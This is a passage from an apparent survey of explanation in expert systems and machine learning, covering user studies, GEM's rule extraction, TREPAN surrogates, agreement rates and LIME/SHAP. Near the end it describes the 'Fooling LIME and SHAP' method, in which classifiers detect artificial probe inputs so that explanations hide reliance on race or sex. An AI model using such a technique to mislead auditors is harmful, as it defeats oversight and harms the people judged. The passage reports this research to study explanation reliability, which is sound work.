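The evidence also comes from people doing an unusually open-ended job. Karsenty and Brézillon pointed out that people seldom need explanations where situations are predictable and procedures well rehearsed, as in aviation. An adviser with three rules for pumps may be closer to aviation in this respect. Karsenty and Brézillon hadn't yet begun to build a system on these principles, so they had no results on whether a program could benefit from its users' explanations as the draughtsman did from the engineer's.

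#### What people explain without being asked

In a second set of recordings, a designer presented a database for managing clothing stocks to its future users. Over four meetings, he gave an average of 25 unrequested explanations and three in response to questions. He spontaneously explained 64 of his 222 proposals (29%). He tended to do so when a proposal was new to the users, when it contradicted something they expected, or when his reasons for it might seem weak.

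Karsenty and Brézillon concluded that the designer was predicting what his listeners would need in order to agree. A user who reads that the database will store each employee's name wants to know what the name is for. Another database designer might want to know whether it duplicates the employee's number. Such a user model demands more than a scale from novice to expert, because the communicator has to anticipate the conclusion the listener is trying to reach.

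The designer never explained how he had reasoned about the structure of the data, such as why he treated an address as a property of an employee rather than as a separate item. The users didn't need that to judge whether the database would meet their needs. This supports Kühn and Birk's view that people who receive a plan mostly want to know whether it is any good. But the users could object immediately, and the designer could change his proposal. A mechanic alone with a program has more need to know which facts it used, because only he can supply any it missed.

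### What the user experiments measured

The builders of the planners described above gave worked examples, but few tested the explanations on users. Johnson and Johnson counted this among the field's main weaknesses and wrote that claims of better explanations should be treated as vacuous without empirical support. *The Use and Effects of Knowledge-Based System Explanations* adds that, since MYCIN, people had assumed that such programs must explain themselves, without any theory of why users would want them to. Teach and Shortliffe's survey had covered only what physicians said they wanted.

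Ye and Johnson (1995), in *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, tested the effect of explanations directly. Twenty practising auditors evaluated the output of a simulated expert system that performed auditing tasks. The system offered three types of explanation, and Ye and Johnson examined how these changed the auditors' beliefs about its conclusions. In terms of the pump adviser, the three types would look like this:

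- A trace explanation gives the steps: the impeller is obstructed and seven is more than five, so rule 2 applies.
- A justification gives the reason behind a step: the store keeps parts for only five years.
- A strategy explanation gives the overall plan: the program identifies the fault first, then chooses between repair and replacement.

Explanations made the advice more acceptable to the auditors, and justification changed their attitudes the most. This fits Clancey's experience that MYCIN's rules left out what students most needed. Justification is also the type of explanation that a solver is least likely to contain.

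Twenty people is a small group for comparing three types of explanation. Acceptance is also a problematic measure, because more of it is good only if the advice is sound. Ye and Johnson expected their results to hold in other fields where decisions depend on judgement, have serious consequences and are hard to verify. In such a field, a user who accepts bad advice because of a persuasive justification may not discover the mistake for a long time, if ever.

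The dissertation *An empirical investigation of the effect of variations in expert system explanation* gives a further reason for caution about users' ratings. Justifications improved users' opinions of the system generally, even of how easy it was to use, which the justifications didn't affect. If justifications can raise ratings of something they don't affect, high ratings for explanations are poor evidence that the explanations are accurate. Users were also less likely to look at an explanation if they had to request it, even with a single keystroke.

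#### The findings that Gregor and Benbasat collected

In *Explanations from intelligent systems* (1999), Gregor and Benbasat reviewed the period's experiments, most of them on knowledge-based systems. They concluded that explanations matter to users when something looks anomalous, when they want to learn, and when they need a particular piece of knowledge to help solve the problem. Well-designed explanations had improved users' performance, their learning and their opinion of the system. Users ignored explanations that took too much effort to obtain, so Gregor and Benbasat recommended displaying explanations automatically where this wouldn't get in the way, or putting them behind hypertext links. They also recommended tying each explanation to the case at hand.

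Gregor and Benbasat drew on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of argument to describe the content of explanations. In that model, a claim depends on data, a warrant connects the data to the claim, and backing supports the warrant. The pump adviser's claim is that the mechanic should replace the pump. The data are the obstruction and the pump's age, the warrant is rule 2, and the backing is the store's policy on parts. A printed trace includes all of these except the backing. They expected that explanations with adequate justification would be more persuasive and lead to more trust, agreement and acceptance.

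That is probably right, but it applies to false explanations too. "Bearings of this age rarely last long after a cleaning" is exactly the kind of backing the model requires, and it would complete the argument for replacing the pump just as well as the sentence about spare parts does.

The gains in performance and learning are better evidence than ratings, because a user can like an explanation and learn nothing from it. But they don't show whether the explanations were faithful, because the sentence about bearings could teach a mechanic something true about pumps without being faithful to the system's reasoning.

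Neither Ye and Johnson nor Gregor and Benbasat reported an outcome that depended on whether users could detect an unfaithful explanation. Ye and Johnson compared types of explanation. To test detection, they would have needed pairs of explanations of the same type, one that matched the solver's reasoning and one that didn't.

This experiment would have been fairly simple to run with a solver as small as the pump adviser. One group of mechanics would read that the program compared the pump's age with a five-year limit, which exists because of the store's parts policy. Another group would read an explanation about the bearings. Both groups would rate the explanation and decide whether to accept the advice, as in the existing studies. They would then predict what the program would recommend for a seven-year-old pump with new bearings. Mechanics who believed the bearing explanation should predict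 cleaning, but the program would recommend replacement.

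## Two-level designs for systems that learn, 1994 to 1998

People had written the knowledge in all the solvers described so far by hand, which was slow. Muggleton and Michie (1996), in *Machine intelligibility and the duality principle*, blamed this slow work for the disappointing results of two large projects, Japan's Fifth Generation programme and the American CYC project. After ten years and hundreds of millions of dollars, CYC had found no large-scale industrial use. By contrast, the developers of the expert system BMT produced 30,000 rules in nine person-years, using a program that derived rules from examples.

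A solver that learns from examples has no author who could give the reasons for its rules. Suppose the pump company trains a program on its maintenance records, which list each pump's pressure, current and age, and whether the staff cleaned or replaced it. The program may learn that staff replace older pumps when the impeller is obstructed. The store's policy on spare parts caused that pattern, but the records don't mention the policy, and no specialist turned it into a limit. XPLAIN could explain its calcium check because the writer had created the check from a fact about automaticity. A learned solver's history consists of the training records and a long series of small numerical adjustments, and the mechanic would learn nothing about spare parts from replaying them.

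Learning also made solvers harder to read. Early learning programs produced decision trees or rules and used them to classify new cases, so the solver and the communicator used the same representation. *Multiple-Knowledge Representations in Concept Learning* (Van de Merckt and Decaestecker, 1995) describes how researchers then turned to methods that coped better with noisy data and with concepts without sharp boundaries. These included neural networks, which store what they learn as numerical weights. Even rule learners began to use statistical matching, so a rule's meaning depended partly on numbers. Van de Merckt and Decaestecker concluded that the most comprehensible representation is usually not the most accurate.

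The evidence for that was mixed. In the early 1990s a European project called Statlog compared about 20 learning methods on about 20 large industrial data sets. Muggleton and Michie report that rule induction had the best average performance, though statistical methods beat it on some data sets. Statlog didn't measure how comprehensible the results were, and researchers disagreed about whether decision trees were easy to understand. Van de Merckt and Decaestecker counted trees among the readable forms, while Muggleton and Michie thought that trees made learned knowledge hard to communicate.

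### Two components, two representations

The proposals Besold and Uckelman mention for splitting a program into a problem-solving component and a communication component come from this period. One is a 1995 workshop paper by Van Someren. According to *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, 2018), Van Someren suggested that the two components need separate but related representations. If so, the proposal separates the knowledge as well as the program modules.

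The other, Askira-Gelman's *Knowledge discovery* (1998), draws on four case studies of programs that learn decision trees. Comprehensibility depended on the subject, the user, the task and the learning method, and a user could have several goals at once. One form of output is therefore unlikely to suit everyone. According to Muggleton and colleagues, Askira-Gelman proposed separating the low-level mechanism from the external representation and adding a way to convert between them, to allow more flexibility.

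Askira-Gelman also stressed, in the same summary, that results should be consistent with what is already known about the subject. This is reasonable advice for a builder checking a learned model, but it is riskier as a rule for the communicator. If the pump adviser has learned a pattern that contradicts everything the mechanic knows, the pattern may come from a mistake in the records, and he needs to see it. A communicator designed to choose descriptions he will recognise would leave it out.

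A simpler kind of two-level design uses the same language for both levels. A learning program can grow a large decision tree and then prune it by cutting off branches that matter little. Besold and Uckelman cite Bohanec and Bratko, who observed in 1994 that a simple but slightly inaccurate definition may be more useful than an exact, very detailed one. Readers can compare the pruned tree with the full one to see which branches are missing, but they can't check a neural network this way because it has no branches.

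### How GEM describes a network

Van de Merckt and Decaestecker wanted to give people a readable description of a solver that was itself unreadable. They started from the observation that people who describe a complex concept such as friendship put it into a few words and lose some of what they know. In their Two-Functional Model, a deep level classifies cases and a shallow level describes the concept to people. An interpretation function between them specifies what the contents of the deep level mean.

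They saw this link as the difference between their design and one that Knight and Gil had proposed in 1991. That design had an efficient "reasoner", which could be a neural network, and a "rationalizer" that explained its output. Van de Merckt and Decaestecker objected that because the two were completely separate, the rationalizer was a tool for convincing users to accept a solution and couldn't explain how the reasoner had reached it. The same objection applies to Rex when few clues reach its communicator.

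Their own system, GEM, classifies cases described by numerical measurements. Its network stores a small number of prototypes, each a point in the space of possible measurements with a class attached. Training moves these points to reduce classification errors and removes redundant ones. If the prototypes are *p*<sub>1</sub>, …, *p*<sub>k</sub>, a new case *x* receives the class of the nearest one, the *p*<sub>j</sub> that minimises ‖*x* − *p*<sub>j</sub>‖.

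Each prototype therefore has a region of its own, containing all the points that are closer to it than to any other prototype. With two measurements, the regions are patches with straight edges and no dents. GEM's interpretation function treats each region as one typical form of the class, so the communicator can describe a concept one region at a time:

1. It discards the training examples that the network gets wrong, on the assumption that they are noise.
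2. It labels each remaining example with the prototype whose region contains it.
3. For each prototype, it finds the smallest box that contains all of these examples. A box is a range for each measurement, so it translates directly into a rule.
4. If the user wants rules without exceptions, it moves the sides of the box inwards until no example of another class remains inside. At each step it chooses the side that will exclude the fewest correct examples.

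The user can instead request as many boxes per prototype as an accurate description needs, which GEM finds by growing a decision tree.

The first step makes the rules depend on the network's behavior. An ordinary rule learner given the same records might add a rule to cover a mistaken entry, but GEM's communicator ignores the entry if the network ignored it.

Suppose a network advises on pumps with an obstructed impeller and looks only at their age. It has learned two prototypes, a cleaned pump aged two years and a replaced pump aged eight, and the boundary is halfway between them, at five. In the records, the cleaned pumps were between one and four years old and the replaced ones between six and twelve. As an explanation, GEM would print one rule to clean pumps aged one to four and another to replace pumps aged six to twelve.

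The second rule correctly predicts the network's advice for the seven-year-old pump. The network reaches that advice by finding that seven is one year away from the replaced prototype and five years away from the cleaned one, not by comparing seven with six. It would also recommend replacing a pump aged five and a half, which no rule covers. The rules therefore cover only some of the network's answers and give a false account of its steps. Besold and Uckelman put GEM among the methods that illustrate a system's behaviour without explaining how the algorithm works, and warn that this could matter where someone has to establish legal liability.

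### What the rules left out

Van de Merckt and Decaestecker tested GEM on seven data sets. Two contained real measurements, of iris flowers and of patients tested for diabetes, and five were artificial. They used small and large training sets, with and without added noise, and ran each test ten times.

One artificial problem, the Diamond, has two classes in a square, with a boundary that is partly slanted. From 400 examples the network arrived at six prototypes, two of them for the second class. The communicator described that class as follows:

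| Prototype | Box with all its examples | Box without exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| P5 | *x* from 5.5 to 19.0, *y* from 0 to 21.5 (79% of the class) | *x* from 5.5 to 14.7, *y* from 0 to 15.0 (40% of the class) |
| P6 | *x* from 0 to 7.0, *y* from 0 to 15.0 (21% of the class) | The same box |

The larger P5 box covers everything it should, but 13% of the examples inside it belong to the other class. Excluding them cuts the rule's coverage by about half, because the sides of a box can't follow a slanted edge. The exception-free rules together cover about 60% of the class.

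Van de Merckt and Decaestecker called this loss the bias cost and measured it as the extra share of cases that the rules miss once GEM has shrunk the boxes. For the Diamond, it was about 16% on the training data and 18% on new data, compared with 0.2% on both for a similar artificial problem whose boundaries suited boxes. A builder can therefore estimate how poorly this kind of rule fits the problem before anyone uses the system. A program that learns only rules can't provide this estimate, because it has nothing more accurate to compare them with.

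The measure can still be too optimistic. On a problem with circular boundaries, it was about 6%, but the exception-free rules missed about 12% of new cases because even the larger boxes missed 6%.

The diabetes data show how much a readable description can omit. The data covered 145 patients, five clinical measurements and three diagnoses. After training on a fifth of the records, the network classified 98% of new cases correctly. The exception-free rules gave a wrong answer for 1% and no answer for 49%. With half the records for training, the network reached 99%, and the rules still gave no answer for 29%.

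Van de Merckt and Decaestecker emphasized the rules' low error rate and described such rules as marking out "safe" areas. Averaged over the data sets, the rules made fewer errors than the network, and they correctly covered at least 70% of cases except when the training set was both small and noisy. But the rules are safe because they leave out the cases near a boundary, which are the cases a user is most likely to question. The mechanic, for example, doesn't need a rule to explain why a twelve-year-old pump has to be replaced, but he will want one for a pump aged five and a half.

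They discussed these results under the heading of fidelity, but they scored both the rules and the network against the correct classes. If the network misdiagnoses a patient and the rule gives the right diagnosis, this method counts the rule as correct even though it doesn't match the network's output. The agreement rate avoids this problem by comparing the two outputs directly.

The published figures put limits on the agreement rate for the smaller diabetes training sets. The rules answered 51% of cases. They could differ from the network only where one of the two was wrong, which is at most 3% of cases (2% for the network plus 1% for the rules). So the two agreed on at least 48 of every 51 cases that the rules answered, or 94%. If a missing answer counts as a disagreement, the rate falls to about half. Either figure would be a fair summary, but they give very different impressions of the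 rules.

The design also limits the builder's choice of solver, although Van de Merckt and Decaestecker presented the split as a way to optimise the solver without worrying about readability. GEM's communicator relies on the solver being made of prototypes with tidy regions. The two researchers acknowledged that a network trained by backpropagation, the standard training method, would cause problems because it draws a single complicated boundary for each class, leaving no separate regions to describe. GEM also accepted only numerical measurements, so it couldn't use a fact such as the pump's manufacturer.

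### A layer that can answer questions

In a paper connected with a research initiative at the telephone company BT, Muggleton and Michie complained that users of ordinary software can't ask the purpose of what a program does, and that a program will repeat the same mistake indefinitely because users can't correct it. They proposed the duality principle, under which software that deals with people should have two connected levels, a declarative one that represents knowledge as statements and a procedural one that does the computing. They wanted users to be able to question the declarative level while the program runs.

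Their example is an electronic diary. Suppose someone has a meeting every Thursday at four for eight weeks. A good diary program of the time could repeat the entry, but the user couldn't tell it to avoid public holidays or a child's birthday. The program also wouldn't detect that it had booked someone to be in two distant places at once.

In a diary built on the duality principle, clicking on a date would also add a fact about the meeting to a database written in logic. The database would contain constraints too, such as that no one can be in two places at once. After the user marked a handful of Thursdays as right or wrong, a learning program could conjecture that the meeting takes place every Thursday except on public holidays. It would translate this rule into English for the user to approve. Ordinary procedural code would still handle the calculations, the display and the mouse.

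The learning program would use inductive logic programming, which takes examples and background facts written as logical statements and produces rules in the same form. Muggleton and Michie thought it was the only branch of machine learning whose results experts could read and publish as new knowledge.

In this design the declarative level directs the procedural one. If the user corrects the rule about holidays, the diary should change its bookings. GEM's rules come from the network and have no effect on it. A doctor who sees that one of the rules is wrong has learned something about the network but can't fix the network by editing the rule. The diary is closer to what Karsenty and Brézillon wanted, a system that lets what the user says affect its reasoning.

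But a programmer could easily break the link between the levels. Suppose that, for speed, the diary works out the eight dates once, when the user approves the rule, and stores them. The government then announces an extra public holiday on one of those Thursdays, and the diary adds it to the database. A user who queries the rule is now told there is no meeting that day, but the calendar on the screen still shows one. Swartout found the same fault in canned text, and it can occur even if both levels were correct when the programmer finished them.

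Muggleton and Michie compared the two levels to a specification and a program. They quoted the computer scientist Tony Hoare, who held that a program satisfies its specification if the specification permits everything the program can be observed to do. This is a good standard to check against because the faulty diary fails it, but they didn't describe how to carry out the check, and the diary was imaginary. They also discussed a real system that had learned to fly a simulated Cessna from recordings of human pilots, with a separate decision tree for each control surface. Michie thought the trees were too low-level to communicate what they had learned and suggested replacing them with rules in logic.

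They also defined an interaction with a machine as intelligible if the concept descriptions that the machine uses in it remain logically equivalent to a subset of the user's own concepts as both sets grow. For example, if the diary's "holiday" covers exactly the days that the user thinks of as holidays, the user and the diary can exchange information about holidays without misunderstanding.

This definition is stricter than asking whether users like an explanation, but it covers only the concepts that appear in the conversation. The diary with the stored dates meets it, since "holiday" means the same thing in the database as it does to the user. An adviser that explained every replacement in terms of worn bearings would also meet it, if it used "worn" in the same sense as the mechanic.

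### Whether people can use what a program has learned

In 1988 Michie set three criteria for learning programs, which Muggleton and colleagues later tested. A program meets the weak criterion if its predictions improve with more data. The strong criterion also requires it to express in symbols what it has learned. The ultra-strong criterion requires it to teach what it has learned to people, who must then perform better than they would after studying the training data alone. GEM's printed rules might satisfy the strong criterion, but only a trial on users could show whether they satisfy the ultra-strong one.

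Muggleton and colleagues knew of no earlier documented attempt to run such a trial. They defined the comprehensibility of a set of rules as how accurately, on average, people can apply the rules to new cases after studying them briefly. They needed a concept that was hard to discover from examples but easy to apply once explained, so they disguised the "grandparent" relation in a family tree as a problem in an invented branch of chemistry. Metagol, an inductive logic programming system, learned rules for the relation from a few examples.

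The participants were 43 cognitive science students who knew the logic programming language Prolog. A group of 22 first studied the examples and tried to find the rules themselves. Thirteen wrote something down, and one was right. The group then answered seven questions, read Metagol's rules and answered seven equivalent questions. The other 21 students did an unrelated task first, then read the rules and answered only the second set of questions.

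| Group | Average score before the rules | Average score after the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Searched for the rules first | 1.76 out of 7 | 5.24 out of 7 |
| Unrelated task first | No test | 4.33 out of 7 |

The first row excludes the student who found the rules and answered everything correctly both times. Including that student would raise the averages only to about 2.0 and 5.3. Practice doesn't explain the gain either, because the second group had no practice and still scored more than twice as high as the first group did without the rules. The difference between the two groups' final scores was not statistically significant.

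The low starting score probably exaggerates the benefit a little. Five of the seven questions required students only to judge whether a relation held, so students who guessed would have got about 2.5 of them right. An average of 1.76 suggests that many didn't try. Some of the later gain may therefore have come from more students trying to answer, though guessing couldn't have produced an average above five.

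In effect, the students showed that they could predict the solver's answer in a new case, the ability that an unfaithful explanation damages. But they had an advantage over GEM's users, because Metagol's rules were the solver and there was no second level to misreport. Even someone who memorised every rule GEM printed from the small diabetes sets would have no prediction for about half the patients.

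The ultra-strong criterion also does not require reasons. The chemistry was fictitious, so there was nothing to know about why a reaction belonged to the class. A mechanic who has read rule 2 could pass the same kind of test by predicting the pump adviser's advice for every age, without knowing why the limit is five years. Under the criterion, this would be a success, although Clancey found this same gap when he taught students with MYCIN's rules.

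#### What makes rules easy to follow

An earlier experiment by the same group, with 78 students, bears on the assumption that short rules are easy. GEM's measure of simplicity, the number of boxes, depends on this assumption. The students read rules for four family relations and answered seven questions about each. If the rules mention only mothers and fathers, "great-grandparent" needs eight rules, one for each combination. With an intermediate relation for "parent", it needs one rule, plus two to define "parent".

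The two versions are logically equivalent, so Muggleton and Michie's definition of intelligibility gives no reason to prefer either. The shorter version helped only in the hardest condition, in which the relations had meaningless names and the students named them only after answering the questions, and even there the effect was marginal (*p* = 0.09). "Ancestor" produced the lowest scores, although it takes only four rules. Its definition refers to itself, since an ancestor is a parent or the parent of an ancestor.

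Students who could name a relation tended to understand it better. Those who recognised "ancestor" averaged 5.75 out of 7, against 3.08 for those who gave a wrong name. Muggleton and colleagues acknowledge that the causation may run either way, because a student who has worked out the answers will find the name more easily. The result still suggests a difficulty for learned solvers. A specialist supplied the word "obstructed" for the hand-written pump adviser. A learning program may store the same intermediate step under an arbitrary label, and someone then has to recognise what it means before it can help a mechanic.

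Rules may not be the best form for a description. Muggleton and colleagues cite a 2011 experiment by Huysmans and others in which people answered faster, more accurately and more confidently with decision tables than with the other formats tested.

#### When a clear explanation does harm

Muggleton and colleagues note that their result holds only when the machine has learned effectively. If Metagol had learned a wrong rule, the students who understood it best would have made the most mistakes. Their trial could hardly have revealed this harm, because students working alone scored so poorly that a wrong rule could have lowered scores only slightly.

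The danger is greater for people who are already good at the task. An experienced mechanic may know that the store now keeps parts for longer, while a network trained on old records still recommends replacing seven-year-old pumps. If a communicator turns that recommendation into a short, clear rule and he follows it, his decisions will get worse. A trial comparing people with and without the rule would detect this if it scored their decisions against what is best for the pump. If it scored them against the network's output, the mechanic would appear to have improved.

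## Models that imitate the solver and what their agreement proves, 1995 to 2026

GEM could describe only networks built from prototypes with tidy regions. A more general approach is to run the solver on many cases and fit a simpler model, called a surrogate, to its outputs. People then read the surrogate instead of the solver. Craven and Shavlik did this in *Extracting Tree-structured Representations of Trained Networks* (1996) with TREPAN, which imitates a neural network with a decision tree.

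### How TREPAN grows its tree

A program that learns a tree from maintenance records soon runs short of them. Each test divides the records between two branches, so a test near the bottom may depend on only a handful. TREPAN avoids the shortage because it can make up another case and run the network on it:

1. It runs the network on the training examples and labels each one with the network's output, even where the records give a different answer.
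2. It looks for the test that best separates the labels. If fewer than 1,000 examples have reached this point in the tree, it makes up the rest and runs the network on those too.
3. It gives each new branch a priority, reach × (1 − agreement). Reach is the share of all cases that arrive at the branch, and agreement is the share of those on which tree and network give the same answer. It extends the branch with the highest priority next.
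4. It ends a branch once almost all the cases there very probably belong to one class, and stops altogether when the tree has 15 tests.

TREPAN makes up a case by picking a value for each feature separately, according to how common the value is in the training data. The case must also pass the tests higher up its branch. A test can require, for example, at least two of low pressure, high current and heavy vibration.

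Craven and Shavlik tried TREPAN on four problems. C4.5, in the table, is a standard program that learns trees directly from the data.

| Problem | Network's accuracy | C4.5 tree's accuracy | TREPAN tree's accuracy | TREPAN tree's agreement with the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| Promoters (DNA sites where the copying of a gene starts) | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
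| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

TREPAN's trees were less accurate than the networks but more accurate than C4.5's trees, although the difference from C4.5 was not statistically significant for promoters. They were also smaller than C4.5's, with an average of 10 tests for protein-coding DNA compared with 155. Craven and Shavlik took small size as a sign that people could understand the trees, but they didn't try the trees on readers.

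### Outputs or internal units

TREPAN needs only the network's inputs and outputs. *Explanation Methods in Deep Learning* (2018) calls such methods pedagogical and contrasts them with decompositional methods, which analyze the network's internal parts, for example by describing each unit with a rule and then combining the rules.

The pedagogical approach works on almost any solver. Craven and Shavlik pointed out that TREPAN could imitate a program that classifies each case by its nearest stored example. They had also found that one family of decompositional methods typically produced rule sets far too complex to understand. The problem is worse in deeper networks, because a decompositional method has to express each layer's units in terms of the layer before. According to *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks* (2020), the rules quickly become unreadable unless each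 one is extremely simple.

But you can't tell from a network's outputs what its intermediate steps were, such as the finding of an obstruction, which was missing from the merged pump rules. If a network had an internal unit for that finding, a decompositional method could report it. TREPAN would build the same tree with or without the unit.

Methods that examine a model's internals can also end up explaining a substitute for the model. Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (2025) replaces parts of a language model with more readable components, called cross-layer transcoders, and then traces the steps in this replacement model. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, warned that such replacements might work by a different mechanism, just as two sorting algorithms can produce the same list. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 conference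 paper, demonstrated the problem in a small artificial model whose workings the researchers knew. The transcoders could turn a computation of several successive steps into a sum of single steps while still matching the model's behaviour. In the pump adviser, the equivalent would be reporting a direct link from pressure and current to "replace" when the program had first found an obstruction.

### What the agreement rate leaves out

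Let *f* be the solver and *g* the surrogate. The agreement rate is

P[*g*(*x*) = *f*(*x*)],

the probability that the two give the same output for a case *x* drawn from a stated set of cases. This is fidelity in the machine-learning sense, not the EES group's. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, describes comparing the two outputs as a common test of surrogates.

Suppose the solver advises on 1,000 pumps with obstructed impellers. For the 950 that are five years old or younger it recommends cleaning, and for the 50 older ones replacement. The surrogate agrees with it on all 950 younger pumps and on 10 of the older ones:

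- overall agreement is (950 + 10) / 1,000 = 96%
- agreement on the older pumps is 10 / 50 = 20%.

The 96% is only one point above the 95% that a surrogate with the single rule "clean every pump" would score. The few cases where a surrogate and its solver disagree can account for most of the solver's value. *Faithful to What?* (2025) similarly found that simple linear surrogates could closely match the outputs of networks that predict numbers, yet predict the real values less well than the networks did. Some did worse than a linear model fitted directly to the data.

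TREPAN's priority formula also gives more weight to common cases. The older pumps make up 5% of all cases and the models disagree on 80% of them, so their priority is 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04. A branch with half of all cases and 90% agreement would have a priority of 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, so TREPAN would extend it first and might reach its limit of 15 tests before it got to the older pumps.

The same thing happens with groups of people. In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) measured agreement separately by sex or race on data about income, bar exams, deaths in intensive care and reoffending. Agreement for disadvantaged groups was up to 21% lower than the average. They also proved that uneven errors in the surrogate distort any judgement of how differently the solver treats two groups. In the pump example, the solver recommends replacement for all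 the older pumps and the surrogate for 20% of them, while neither recommends it for any of the younger pumps. Someone who studied only the surrogate would therefore put the gap between the two groups at 20 percentage points instead of 100. Giving the groups equal weight while fitting the surrogate narrowed the differences in agreement in some settings but did not eliminate them.

Builders looking for faults care most about the cases the solver gets wrong, so *NN2Rules* (2022) reports agreement on the network's errors separately. Craven and Shavlik didn't, but their figures for promoters allow an estimate. Tree and network disagreed on 14.3% of the test cases, and since a piece of DNA either is a promoter or isn't, exactly one of them was right each time. The network was 3 percentage points more accurate than the tree, so the network alone was right in about 8.7% of all test cases and the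 tree alone in about 5.7%. The network was wrong in 9.4% of cases, so the tree repeated its error in only about 3.7% of cases, or 40% of the network's errors. Someone using this tree to find out why the network had misjudged a piece of DNA would, more often than not, have found that the tree classified it correctly.

### Full agreement with the wrong reason

Now suppose the solver doesn't use age. The manufacturer changed its serial number format five years ago, so only pumps more than five years old have the old format. The solver recommends replacement when it finds the old format, and the surrogate does so when the pump is more than five years old. They agree on all 1,000 pumps, but every explanation that cites age is unfaithful.

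As with the sentence about spare parts, the tester needs an exception, here a seven-year-old pump with a new-format serial number. The solver recommends cleaning it, and the surrogate recommends replacing it. TREPAN would probably find this disagreement on its own if the serial format were among its features. After splitting the pumps by age, it would have only 50 older examples and would generate 950 more. Because it picks each feature's value separately, about 95% of the generated pumps would have the new format, and the network would recommend cleaning them. TREPAN would then add a test of the serial number. But the corrected tree and the one that tests only age would both score 100% on real pumps, so the published agreement rate wouldn't show which was better.

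Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, describes a dispute over COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS's scores, found that the model depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin replied that criminal history and age are correlated with race, so a surrogate model can use race to imitate a program that uses only criminal history and age.

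Even a correct report that the solver reads serial numbers would not explain why pumps fail. Oh and Jin (2026) make this point about science in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*. A model can predict well, and an explanation can describe it accurately, even if the model does not work the way the world does.

#### Language models as surrogates for one another

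Researchers can't inspect the internal workings of most commercial language models, so they often study an open model instead. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) tested whether this is justified. They gave eleven models yes-or-no questions about a passage and measured how strongly each model preferred one answer. Then they deleted one sentence at a time from the passage and recorded how much each deletion changed the preference.

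For each pair of models, *r*² measures the share of the variation in one model's results that the other's can account for. Its median was 0.718 for the preferences and only 0.451 for the effects of deleting sentences. With single words deleted instead, the medians were 0.719 and 0.168.

These numbers somewhat exaggerate the difference. Two models can have similar preferences largely because both distinguish "yes" questions from "no" questions. Chlenski and colleagues found medians of 0.498 and 0.428 for questions whose correct answer was yes, and 0.407 and 0.429 for those whose correct answer was no. Among questions that both models answered correctly, agreement was higher on the effects of deletions than on preferences. The study therefore establishes that agreement on answers is a poor measure of agreement on reasons, but not that models always agree less on reasons than on answers.

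Chlenski and colleagues used the open model Qwen 2.5-14B as a surrogate for OpenAI's GPT-4o and found that some explanations applied to GPT-4o better than others. In the third of questions where one sentence gave the strongest support for the answer, the most important sentence was the same for both models 82% of the time, compared with 29% by chance. In the remaining questions, it was the same only 47% of the time.

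### Surrogates for a single case

TREPAN describes the whole solver in one tree, while two popular later methods, LIME and SHAP, explain one output at a time. LIME makes many altered copies of a case, runs the solver on them and fits a simple linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies close to the original. For a seven-year-old pump, the model might have a large positive coefficient for age and a small one for current. SHAP also assigns a number to each feature, using a method from game theory that averages the feature's contribution over many combinations of the other features.

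Both methods rely on artificial cases, which differ noticeably from real ones. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) exploited this difference in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* by building classifiers that relied entirely on race or sex for realistic cases but on a harmless feature for artificial ones. The explanations from LIME and SHAP looked innocuous. They could describe the classifiers' behaviour on the artificial cases well enough, but the classifiers never treated a real defendant or loan applicant that way. A regulator who saw only the explanations might have approved a system that decided by race.

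#### Reliability in recent studies

Explanations can be uninformative even when the builder is honest. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) considered a user who knows only the solver's general type of function. From the solver's output for one case, the user can rule out every function of that type that would give a different output, and an explanation lets the user rule out more. They call the explanation informative if the set of remaining functions is less complex than it was with the output alone. They proved that SHAP explanations are not informative about decision trees in general but are informative about shallow ones.

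Suppose the mechanic learns that age was decisive for his seven-year-old pump. He can infer a good deal about other pumps if he knows that the solver has only three short rules, but if it might be a decision tree of any depth, it could give a quite different result for a pump aged seven years and one month. Günther and colleagues suggest that developers disclose how simple the solver is, or give explanations that they guarantee for a neighbourhood of similar cases. Their claim that explanations of complex solvers provide no tangible information is too strong, because an explanation that is uninformative by their definition can still rule out some of the functions the solver might compute.

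In experiments, the faithfulness of explanations varied widely between data sets. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) reports that SHAP and LIME explanations each failed a test of faithfulness 6% of the time on housing data. On wine data, SHAP failed 26% of the time and LIME 20%. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) reports a median *R*² of 0.545 for LIME's linear models, so the typical model reproduced only slightly more than half of the variation in the solver's output near the case it explained. About a fifth of the models scored below 0.5.

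Explanations also tend to be worse when users need them most. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) found that faithfulness scores were usually lower for cases the models got wrong, particularly with LIME. It also suggests that some scores may be too high because the test and the explanation method alter cases in similar ways. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) points out that a surrogate can fit a neighbourhood well on average but be wrong for the cases its explanation singles out. As a remedy, it studies requiring the surrogate to match the solver at the case in question.

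Outsiders have trouble checking such explanations. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) studied auditors who collect a provider's decisions and explanations and check them for contradictions. When the data has many features, the auditors may need an enormous number of queries, because each explanation covers only a small region and few cases fall in the same region.

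### Rudin's argument that explanations must be wrong

Rudin thinks better surrogates won't solve the problem, because any separate explanation must misrepresent the model somewhere. "Explanations must be wrong," she writes. An explanation completely faithful to what the model computes would equal the model, and nobody would need the original. If a surrogate agrees with the model 90% of the time, one explanation in ten is wrong, and a user who can't tell which one has no good reason to trust any of them.

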